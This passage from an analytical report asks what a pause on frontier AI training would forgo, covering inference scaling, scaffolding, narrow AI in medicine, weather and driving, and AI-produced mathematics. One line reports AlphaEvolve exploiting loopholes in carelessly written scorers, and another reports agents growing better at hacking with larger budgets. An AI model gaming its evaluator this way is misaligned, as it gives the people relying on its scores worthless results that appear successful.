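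Light post-training would mean collecting past errors in such reports, with their causes, and training the model on them. The computing is often cheap, but the data may be expensive. For one maths checker that Davidson and colleagues describe, people labelled 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take over a thousand hours even at five seconds a step. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is a common shortcut that works well for small models. But it can't improve the strongest model, and no stronger model would arrive during a pause.

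### Fifty tries at a hard problem

Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5 per cent of the time. If its tries are independent, the chance that fifty in a row fail is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 92 per cent. When a computer can check each answer, the user can stop at the first right one. On average that takes twenty tries per solution, so each solution costs twenty times as much as a single try.

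A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has to pick one of the fifty at random, and is still right only 5 per cent of the time. If a checker accepts every right answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is right only 34 per cent of the time, however many tries the model gets. If it accepts only one in a hundred of the wrong answers, the figure rises to 84 per cent.

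Choosing the most common answer works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 500 maths problems that a small model had tried 256 times each. At least one attempt was right for 88 per cent of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45 per cent, and that share hardly rose after about 64 tries. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60 to 69 per cent, but the share for which the system chose a right answer stayed at 38 per cent.

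The 92 per cent figure is also too high for most real collections of problems. If a model solves half of the problems 10 per cent of the time and the rest never, its average success rate is still 5 per cent, but with fifty tries at each problem it will solve just under half of them.

Repeated attempts should help a lot with proofs and code, where a proof checker or a set of tests can reject bad answers with little effort, but much less with advice or strategy. Someone who asks for fifty business plans still has to choose one, and may not learn for years whether it was good.

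### What larger budgets have bought

The UK's AI Security Institute measured how much six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 improved when they could generate and read more tokens (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
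| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems. The small gains in software are less discouraging than they look, because the usual limits already allow long runs. Letting models revise and resubmit their work added 14 points on SWE-Bench Pro, and nearly all of that gain came within four submissions.

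On HealthBench, by contrast, a limit 600 times higher brought almost no improvement. When the researchers split the same budget over ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of conversations with an answer above their threshold did rise, from 50 to 78 per cent. But the grader identified the best answer using a checklist doctors had written for that conversation, and no such checklist exists for a new patient. Models working without feedback sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On every test in the table, the researchers credited a model with its best submission, whether or not the model could identify it, so ordinary users should expect smaller gains.

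### The same model with different scaffolding

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which new scaffolding made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 46 to 55 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, and GPT-5.4 from 70 to 77 per cent on a version of TerminalBench. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Opus 4.5 scored 38, 48 or 62 per cent depending on its scaffolding.

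Other comparisons found that changing the scaffold did little to improve results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding scaffolds probably did no better than METR's own simpler ones. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, though the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. *BankerToolBench* (2026) likewise found that the scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a large effect on how long it took. Poor scaffolding can evidently make a model perform much worse, but once the scaffolding is competent, improving it further may do more to cut costs than to extend what the model can do. Lower costs would still be useful during a pause, because price alone keeps some people from using the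 best models.

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, scaffolding often matters more than the choice of model. They limit this claim to models of comparable ability, so it doesn't cover the difference between existing models and the next generation, which a pause would forgo. Figures in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) suggest that a new generation can matter more than scaffolding. With the same scaffolding, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised the score on a software test from 49 to 73 per cent. Scores for Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.5, ranged from 73 to 78 per cent with different scaffolds.

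Better scaffolding would also improve the newer models that a pause prevents. If it raised the benefit from old and new models by the same proportion, a pause would preserve the same share of the benefit in any given year. The share would rise only if older models gained more, and the evidence that they do is mixed. On the same software test, scores for the older GPT-4o ranged from 23 to 39 per cent with different scaffolding, a much wider spread than for Opus. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models gain less from separate attempts. But on FrontierMath, the two oldest models they tested stopped improving at smaller budgets, while most of the newer ones kept improving.

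A pause might also help because, as Mowshowitz argues, the effort of adapting a model is more worthwhile once progress stalls. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, supports this argument. It found that the same scaffolding helps some models and not others, so engineers have to redo some of this work whenever a new model appears.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how much a good automatic evaluator can improve the results of a model that has already finished training. Gemini models propose changes to a program, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The models' weights stay the same. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. Google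 also used it to find a better way of scheduling work in its data centres, which frees 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems. On an easy one, a cheap model could beat the published record for a few dollars, but on a harder one it couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes in the scoring, so it gave worthless answers when the evaluator was carelessly written. They found that it worked best on problems that needed a new combination of standard ideas, and that it was probably the wrong tool for those that needed a deep new insight.

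AlphaEvolve also did much better when an expert used it. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The supply of such experts could limit what a frozen model achieves, even with unlimited computing.

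Practical uses have followed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports 30 per cent fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. In work on electricity grids, it helped another Google model find workable solutions in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. Newer Gemini models may have contributed to some of these later results, but the method doesn't depend on Google's best models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) used models whose weights anyone can download, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine tests.

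### Long tasks

Small errors add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the result, it succeeds at a hundred-step task only 37 per cent of the time. Scaffolding that catches and repairs half of the mistakes would raise this to 61 per cent. A better model that got 99.9 per cent of steps right would reach 90 per cent without repairs.

Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish between improving the model, which reduces the number of errors, and improving the scaffolding, which affects how soon the model detects them. During a pause, engineers would have to rely mostly on catching errors. That is fairly easy when a program crashes, but much harder when a legal memo rests on a mistaken assumption that nothing later exposes.

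### What a strict pause might forbid

An inference-only pause would rule out even light post-training. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would allow some, if officials counted the extra training separately from the original run. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Post-training that used 1 per cent of that, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP, would need approval under the treaty, while post-training that used 0.01 per cent would not. For a model trained with more than five times as much compute as GPT-4, post-training that used 1 per cent of the original compute would exceed the treaty's limit.

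Work on scaffolding could also violate the treaty's limits on research, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes as covering work that makes AI more capable in general. A tool for reading one hospital's referral letters would presumably be allowed, but a much better general-purpose agent might not be. Even AlphaEvolve could be restricted, because Google used it to shorten Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which is the kind of work that a ban on AI research by AI is meant to stop.

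The same methods can also make a frozen model more dangerous. A hacker, like someone proving a theorem, can easily tell whether an attempt has worked. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at a limit of 50 million tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets made agents better at attacking systems but not meaningfully better at investigating attacks. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety margin when deciding whether a model is safe to release, because people may later find ways to make it more capable. Barnett notes that longer runs alone might make existing models dangerous enough to require the controls on inference that Scher and colleagues foresaw. Limits on long runs would also remove some of the gains in mathematics and code.

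## What has narrow AI achieved in medicine, science and transport?

Under a pause like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, most new progress would have to come from narrow AI. Whether narrow AI could provide it depends on how much good these systems already do and what limits them. If a system's benefits are held up by clinical trials or a lack of better data, a halt to frontier training would do little to delay them further.

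### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists solved about 130,000 of them in half a century. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind announced in late 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, often about as accurately as an experiment would. It learned to do this from the shapes biologists had already solved. Anyone can now download its predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

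Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures than other structural biologists, but published only 2.5 per cent more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely as others to be cited in a clinical article. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the analysis.

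Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked at the whole field and found that the number of structures solved by experiment had barely changed. The two results can both be true, because some of the 45 per cent may reflect who used AlphaFold. Hill and Stein cite evidence that the most productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but matching can't remove it entirely.

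Hill and Stein also use a better method to estimate what the predictions caused, comparing proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold with those that did not. Only 8 per cent of the roughly 570,000 well-catalogued proteins they studied had one. Because the structures of these proteins were already known, the predictions added little to what people knew about them, but they added a great deal about the rest. After 2021, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins grew by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the solved ones, and the gap reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) likewise finds that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out.

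Hill and Stein have found no shift so far in early-stage drug research towards the newly predicted proteins. They counted experiments that test whether a potential drug binds to a protein. Their data are noisy and leave out work that companies keep secret. Still, a plausible reason for the result is that a company can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein would help a patient. Researchers have to establish that in cells and animals, and hardly anyone had studied most of these proteins before. American government researchers estimate that drugs could target up to 4,500 human proteins, but approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of them.

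A more accurate AlphaFold would probably do little about this. The predictions already exist, and biologists could keep working through them during any of the four kinds of pause. A different kind of AI, one that could do the missing biology, would help much more.

### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, run from Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that arrangement or to one in which a program called Transpara first rated each scan's risk of cancer. Most scans then had one reader, those with the highest risk had two, and the program marked anything suspicious. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The table combines results from Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

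| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The second row matters most for judging safety, because cancers that appear between screenings tend to be aggressive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 of these cancers with AI and 93 without, a 12 per cent lower rate. That difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and the top of that range is just under the limit. So the trial is good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without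 missing many more cancers, but it doesn't establish that they miss fewer.

The benefit of the extra detections is also unclear. For every 1,000 women, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers, but only 0.2 fewer were found over the next two years. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

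*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara on 117,709 old Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1 per cent. But for cancers that surfaced between screenings, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5 per cent compared with 45.0. Some of these tumours were probably not visible on the scans, in which case no program could have found them. The newer version also gave its highest score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily.

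For now, adoption seems to limit the benefit more than the software does. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says a clinic mostly just has to connect the program to its existing computers, and many Swedish regions have begun to do so. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes similar gains in ordinary use. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings while false alarms fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

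Other detection tools have done well. In one trial of 685 colonoscopies that Sánchez reviews, software that points out possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40 to 55 per cent. Most of the additional growths were small, and the trial didn't follow patients long enough to count cancers. Doctors may come to rely on such tools. In another study, doctors working without AI found growths in 28 per cent of patients before their clinics adopted it and 22 per cent afterwards. The study only compared results before and after adoption, so something else may explain the fall.

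### Drugs

In most AI-assisted drug research, software helps with one step. For Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, AI helped choose both the protein to target and the molecule to block it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. One program searched patients' biological data and scientific texts for a promising target and ranked a protein called TNIK highly. Others then generated molecules that might block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from the target to a molecule ready for safety studies took about 18 months.

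*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a phase 2a trial in China that gave 71 patients one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, since the disease normally makes breathing steadily worse. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. A few patients had liver problems. When the results came out, the drug's developers wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug discovered by AI had yet made it through clinical testing.

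Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a phase 3 trial in July and gave the drug to its first patient in September. The company hopes to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and have results in December 2029, and approval could follow in September 2030, according to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. Even if AI had designed the drug in a day instead of 18 months, approval would come no earlier than spring 2029. A better model could help more by picking targets that are more likely to work, because most drugs that enter trials fail. One drug is too few to show whether AI picks better targets than people do.

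Narrow AI has also helped find potential antibiotics. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues at MIT trained a small model on 2,335 molecules that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. They then used it to search about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates and found halicin, which had once been investigated as a diabetes treatment. Halicin cured mice of infections that resist many antibiotics. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), another MIT team used AI to design new molecules and made 24 of them. Seven killed bacteria selectively, and two of these worked in mice, one against gonorrhoea and the other against a skin infection caused by MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium.

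These are real discoveries, and the models behind them needed little data or computing. Making the molecules was harder. Chemical suppliers could produce only two of one group of 80 promising designs. The bigger obstacle is that a new antibiotic earns its maker little money, because doctors rightly reserve it for infections that resist the old ones. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy within a year. Neither a better narrow model nor a more capable general one would solve this financial problem, but governments could by paying companies for having a good antibiotic available instead of for each dose sold.

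### Weather

Weather forecasting may be narrow AI's clearest success. Conventional forecasting uses a supercomputer to solve equations for how air moves. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change, and can then produce a forecast in minutes on a single chip.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts in 2025 alongside those from its physics model, which is among the world's best. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* says the AI model's errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics model's for most variables up to 15 days ahead. For rain, that gives up to a day of extra warning. The AI model is also substantially better at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, but tends to underestimate their strength. It works on a coarser grid, and ECMWF still considers the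 physics model indispensable for fine detail.

Forecasts matter most for extreme weather, and researchers disagree about whether AI or physics models predict it better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes a large study by Zhang and colleagues, which concluded that physics models are better at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and another study that found AI slightly better on the most extreme 5 per cent of heat and wind events. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that studies like Zhang's compare two different kinds of forecast. Many AI models learn by minimising squared error, which trains them to predict an average. If 36 and 42 degrees are equally likely, such a model predicts 39, and so misses a record of 42 if it occurs. A single run of a physics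 model might predict 42.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of what might happen. In 2022, between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures on land were higher than anything in ECMWF's physics ensemble. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent. A routine statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but the corrected forecasts then predicted records too often and scored worse than AI overall. This seems to answer the criticism for heat, but the comparison covers only one year and does not address the strength of storms.

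The largest attempt to get such forecasts to poor people was in India. Farmers there need to know when the monsoon will reach them, since seeds planted in a brief early shower can die in the dry spell that follows. In 2025 the government sent local forecasts, up to four weeks ahead, to 38 million farmers. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, which started from what a farmer would expect without any forecast. In one region, the chance of the rains starting in the week after 26 June was 9 per cent based on historical dates alone, but 42 per cent for a farmer who could see that they hadn't started yet. At longer ranges, the AI models on their own did not reliably beat this kind of estimate, so sending out their predictions might have left some farmers worse informed.

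The team combined two AI models with the historical statistics, giving each more weight at the ranges where it was most reliable. By a standard measure of error, the combined forecast was about 15 per cent more accurate than the statistics alone at one week ahead, and still somewhat better at four weeks. It also predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's advance that year. Agri Times reports government figures that 31 to 52 per cent of farmers changed their planting decisions, but the figures don't measure how much they gained. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that India's weather service launched its own system in May 2026, covering 3,196 local districts called blocks.

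Model quality limits these forecasts, because no current AI model can predict rainfall well 45 or 60 days ahead. But improving weather models mostly requires better weather data, and most current models depend on a physics-based system to turn raw observations into an estimate of the atmosphere's starting state. A chatbot trained on ten times as much text would do little to improve forecasts. Of the cases here, this one best supports the idea that a field can keep improving while frontier training is stopped.

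### Driverless cars

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. In the company's own analysis, they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...", Fortune, November 2026). Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the difference is large enough that moderate flaws in the comparison would not erase it. The cars have not yet driven far enough to show much about deaths. Americans have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so ordinary drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

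On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a closed construction zone and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody crashed or got hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, November 2026, "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day").

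Most of the potential benefit lies in driving that Waymo doesn't do. Its 270 million miles are less than 0.01 per cent of what Americans drive in one year. To grow, it needs more cars, permission from more cities and states, and money. The freeway incidents suggest that it also needs better software. A human driver understands an unfamiliar road closure because people know what cones, flares and police cars are for. General models have this kind of broad knowledge, so driving may gain more from general AI than weather forecasting does. Even so, during most kinds of pause, Waymo could keep training its system on the growing number of odd situations it has recorded.

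### Materials that nobody needed

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a model that predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals, had found 2.2 million new ones, about 380,000 of them especially promising. On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, guided partly by such predictions. The results seemed to be an advance for materials science comparable to AlphaFold's in biology.

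Chemists who examined the results were much less impressed. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, reviewed a sample of GNoME's crystals and found scant evidence of any that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined A-Lab's products and concluded that it had made no new materials. The lab's software had misread some of the X-ray measurements. The predictions also gave every element its own fixed places in the crystal, but different elements often share places in real materials, so some of the "new" crystals were really known compounds with their atoms mixed up.

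AlphaFold could be tested in a blind prediction contest that protein researchers had held since 1994, in which entrants had to match shapes that experimenters had solved but not yet published. GNoME's developers could check their predictions mainly against other calculations of stability, and stable materials were never scarce. A battery maker wants a material that also conducts well, survives thousands of charges and costs little to produce. Few public data exist on such properties, partly because companies guard them and researchers seldom publish failures. Laboratories could collect that data during a pause, but the work would be slow, and predicting more stable crystals would not speed it up.

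### Does narrow AI depend on general AI?

Opponents of a pause can object that narrow AI has depended on general AI. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, a technique that became prominent through machine translation and now underlies chatbots. Several weather models use diffusion, which first became famous for generating pictures. Narrow and general AI use the same chips, and many researchers have worked on both. Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, GNoME and some of the best weather models, was founded to build general AI. The software that chose rentosertib's target is built partly on pretrained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*.

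The objection is right about the history but weaker as a prediction, because most of what narrow AI has borrowed would still be available during a pause. Researchers could still use published methods such as attention and diffusion. Existing general models could still write code for biologists and meteorologists, unless the controls extended to inference. Chips might even become cheaper for a while, as companies that had bought them for frontier training looked for other uses.

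During a pause, narrow AI would miss out on new ideas from general AI research and lose some of its funding. Demand from general AI now pays for much of the improvement in chips, and Google can afford a team working on proteins partly because it expects to profit from AI in general. If investors lost interest in the field, such teams might shrink. But smaller specialised companies made Transpara and rentosertib, and public institutions run many of the weather models. These losses would probably do narrow AI little damage in a pause of two or three years, but over twenty years the missing ideas and slower progress in chips could matter a lot.

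Deciding which systems are narrow is harder. Protein language models learn much as chatbots do, by filling in hidden parts of a sequence, but the sequence is made of amino acids instead of words. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes ESM3, which can predict a protein's shape, suggest its function or design a new protein. These could count as one kind of task, working with proteins, or as several, so it is unclear whether ESM3 is narrow. Its largest version took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train, which would have put it over the draft treaty's limit.

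Genome language models do the same with DNA, and they show that narrow systems can be dangerous. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. A model that could design viruses that infect people would also be narrow by almost any definition, but few supporters of a pause would want to exempt it. Hill and Stein mention that AlphaFold's developers originally left viral proteins out of its public database as a safety precaution, which also withheld them from people trying to make vaccines.

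## What have general models contributed, and would older ones have sufficed?

AlphaFold and the weather models each learned from one kind of data, carefully recorded over decades. General models have done their most impressive work where a computer can check the answer, especially in mathematics and software. Most of that work dates from the second half of 2026, so we can ask what an earlier pause would have prevented.

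### Mathematics in 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. Fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 through 2025, with never more than four in one year.

Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People can then trust a proof without understanding it, as long as the theorem stated in the code is the one they wanted to prove.

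One of these results is the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 proposal that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case of that conjecture only in 2025. Their work built on results by at least six other mathematicians, according to UBC's *Josh Zahl and Hong Wang Prove the Kakeya Conjecture in Three Dimensions*. OpenAI had its proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and outside experts then advised on how to release the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data", which mathematicians still have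 to turn into understanding.

On 26 October, the day it published that result, OpenAI also announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. Five outside experts reviewed the proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, but not whether it proved what OpenAI had announced. The first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, so the reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly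 credited the earlier human work on which the construction rests.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with internal Claude models. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day, and it passed. No readable version exists.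 Alpöge's attempt at one ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had used no AI and had shown it to colleagues months earlier. They are still checking it. If it is correct, AI hardly sped up the proof of this theorem. But AI must have sped up solutions to most of the 32 problems by more than that, given how slowly people had been solving problems of that kind.

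### Four thousand attempts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is better evidence of how often a model succeeds than famous theorems are, because the company said how many problems it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that an internal model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. OpenAI says 63 per cent of those results are full solutions, which is about 6 per cent of the problems attempted. Lean certificates cover 42 per cent of the 372. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

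A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result, including failures, was about $1,000 to $11,000, still far less than a mathematician's annual salary. A few results took far more computing, including a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues list that proof among the release's "staggering" results, but Alpöge's proof surpassed it six and a half weeks later.

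How original is this work? *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) sorts AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The emphasis on counterexamples now looks outdated, since they make up only 21 per cent of the October results, and djbinder finds that they are slightly rarer among AI's solutions to prominent problems than among people's. The point about known techniques may still be largely right. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems, because experts avoid a problem once it has a reputation for difficulty.

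If Sutherland is right, existing models could keep producing new theorems for years during a pause. OpenAI's 4,000 problems were only a selection, and an attempt costs little. But the problems left after each round would probably be harder.

The mathematical results have had almost no practical value so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct application of any October result. He expects some once people understand the ideas, and thinks that complaining about the delay misunderstands how mathematics drives progress in the rest of science. A later result, the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI's models, comes closer to practical use. The hypothesis was a widely held belief about how slow any method for solving certain logic puzzles must be, and hundreds of papers had used it to argue that faster algorithms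 for other problems were impossible. The disproof undercuts those arguments but doesn't provide the faster algorithms.

### From AlphaProof to general models

Two years earlier, the leading AI system for mathematics was a specialized one. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Their score was worth a silver medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then searched for a formal proof, somewhat as a chess program searches for a move, and took up to three days on some problems. But its training relied on a general model, Gemini, which had translated a huge stock of practice problems into Lean.

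*Nature* published DeepMind's paper in November 2025, according to Lean's own history, but by then general models had overtaken the system it described. In July 2025, several solved five of the six Olympiad problems, and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. In February 2026, models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about points in a plane. OpenAI says this was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem.

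This counts against relying on narrow AI, at least in mathematics. A prover that only works in Lean can't use the literature, which is written in English and other human languages. General models can read the papers, borrow a method from a distant field, sketch an argument and then write it in Lean. They are also much easier to use. Geordie Williamson, who used earlier machine learning in his research, told Quanta Magazine that an experiment that once took him two weeks now takes 20 minutes.

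Some of general models' progress in mathematics presumably comes from heavy training on the subject, where a computer can mark the answers, rather than from breadth. No lab appears to have published the cleanest comparison, between a general model and one trained only on mathematics with the same budget. Broad training seems to have made models better at mathematics, but their mathematical skill has not made them good at Patel's video editing. A supporter of narrow AI could therefore still hope to train a model that is superb at mathematics and mediocre at most other things, though it might need nearly all of a general model's training data.

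### Cryptography and checked software

General models have contributed to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. In July 2026 Anthropic reported two weaknesses in cryptographic methods, after spending $100,000 running its Mythos Preview model, according to Willison (2026). On 30 November it published four papers that an internal Claude model had produced on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers (The Record, December 2026, "AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say"). One describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack doesn't break the American standards now coming into use, but expects it to improve (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026, "Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings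 on Lattice Cryptography").

Discovering an attack on encryption is a benefit if the people who design and install encryption hear of it before anyone can use it, which seems to have happened here. A pause that prevented the discovery would have left everyone relying on systems with a weakness they didn't know about. But an attacker can't exploit a flaw that nobody has found, so the value of finding it early depends on how soon someone else would have.

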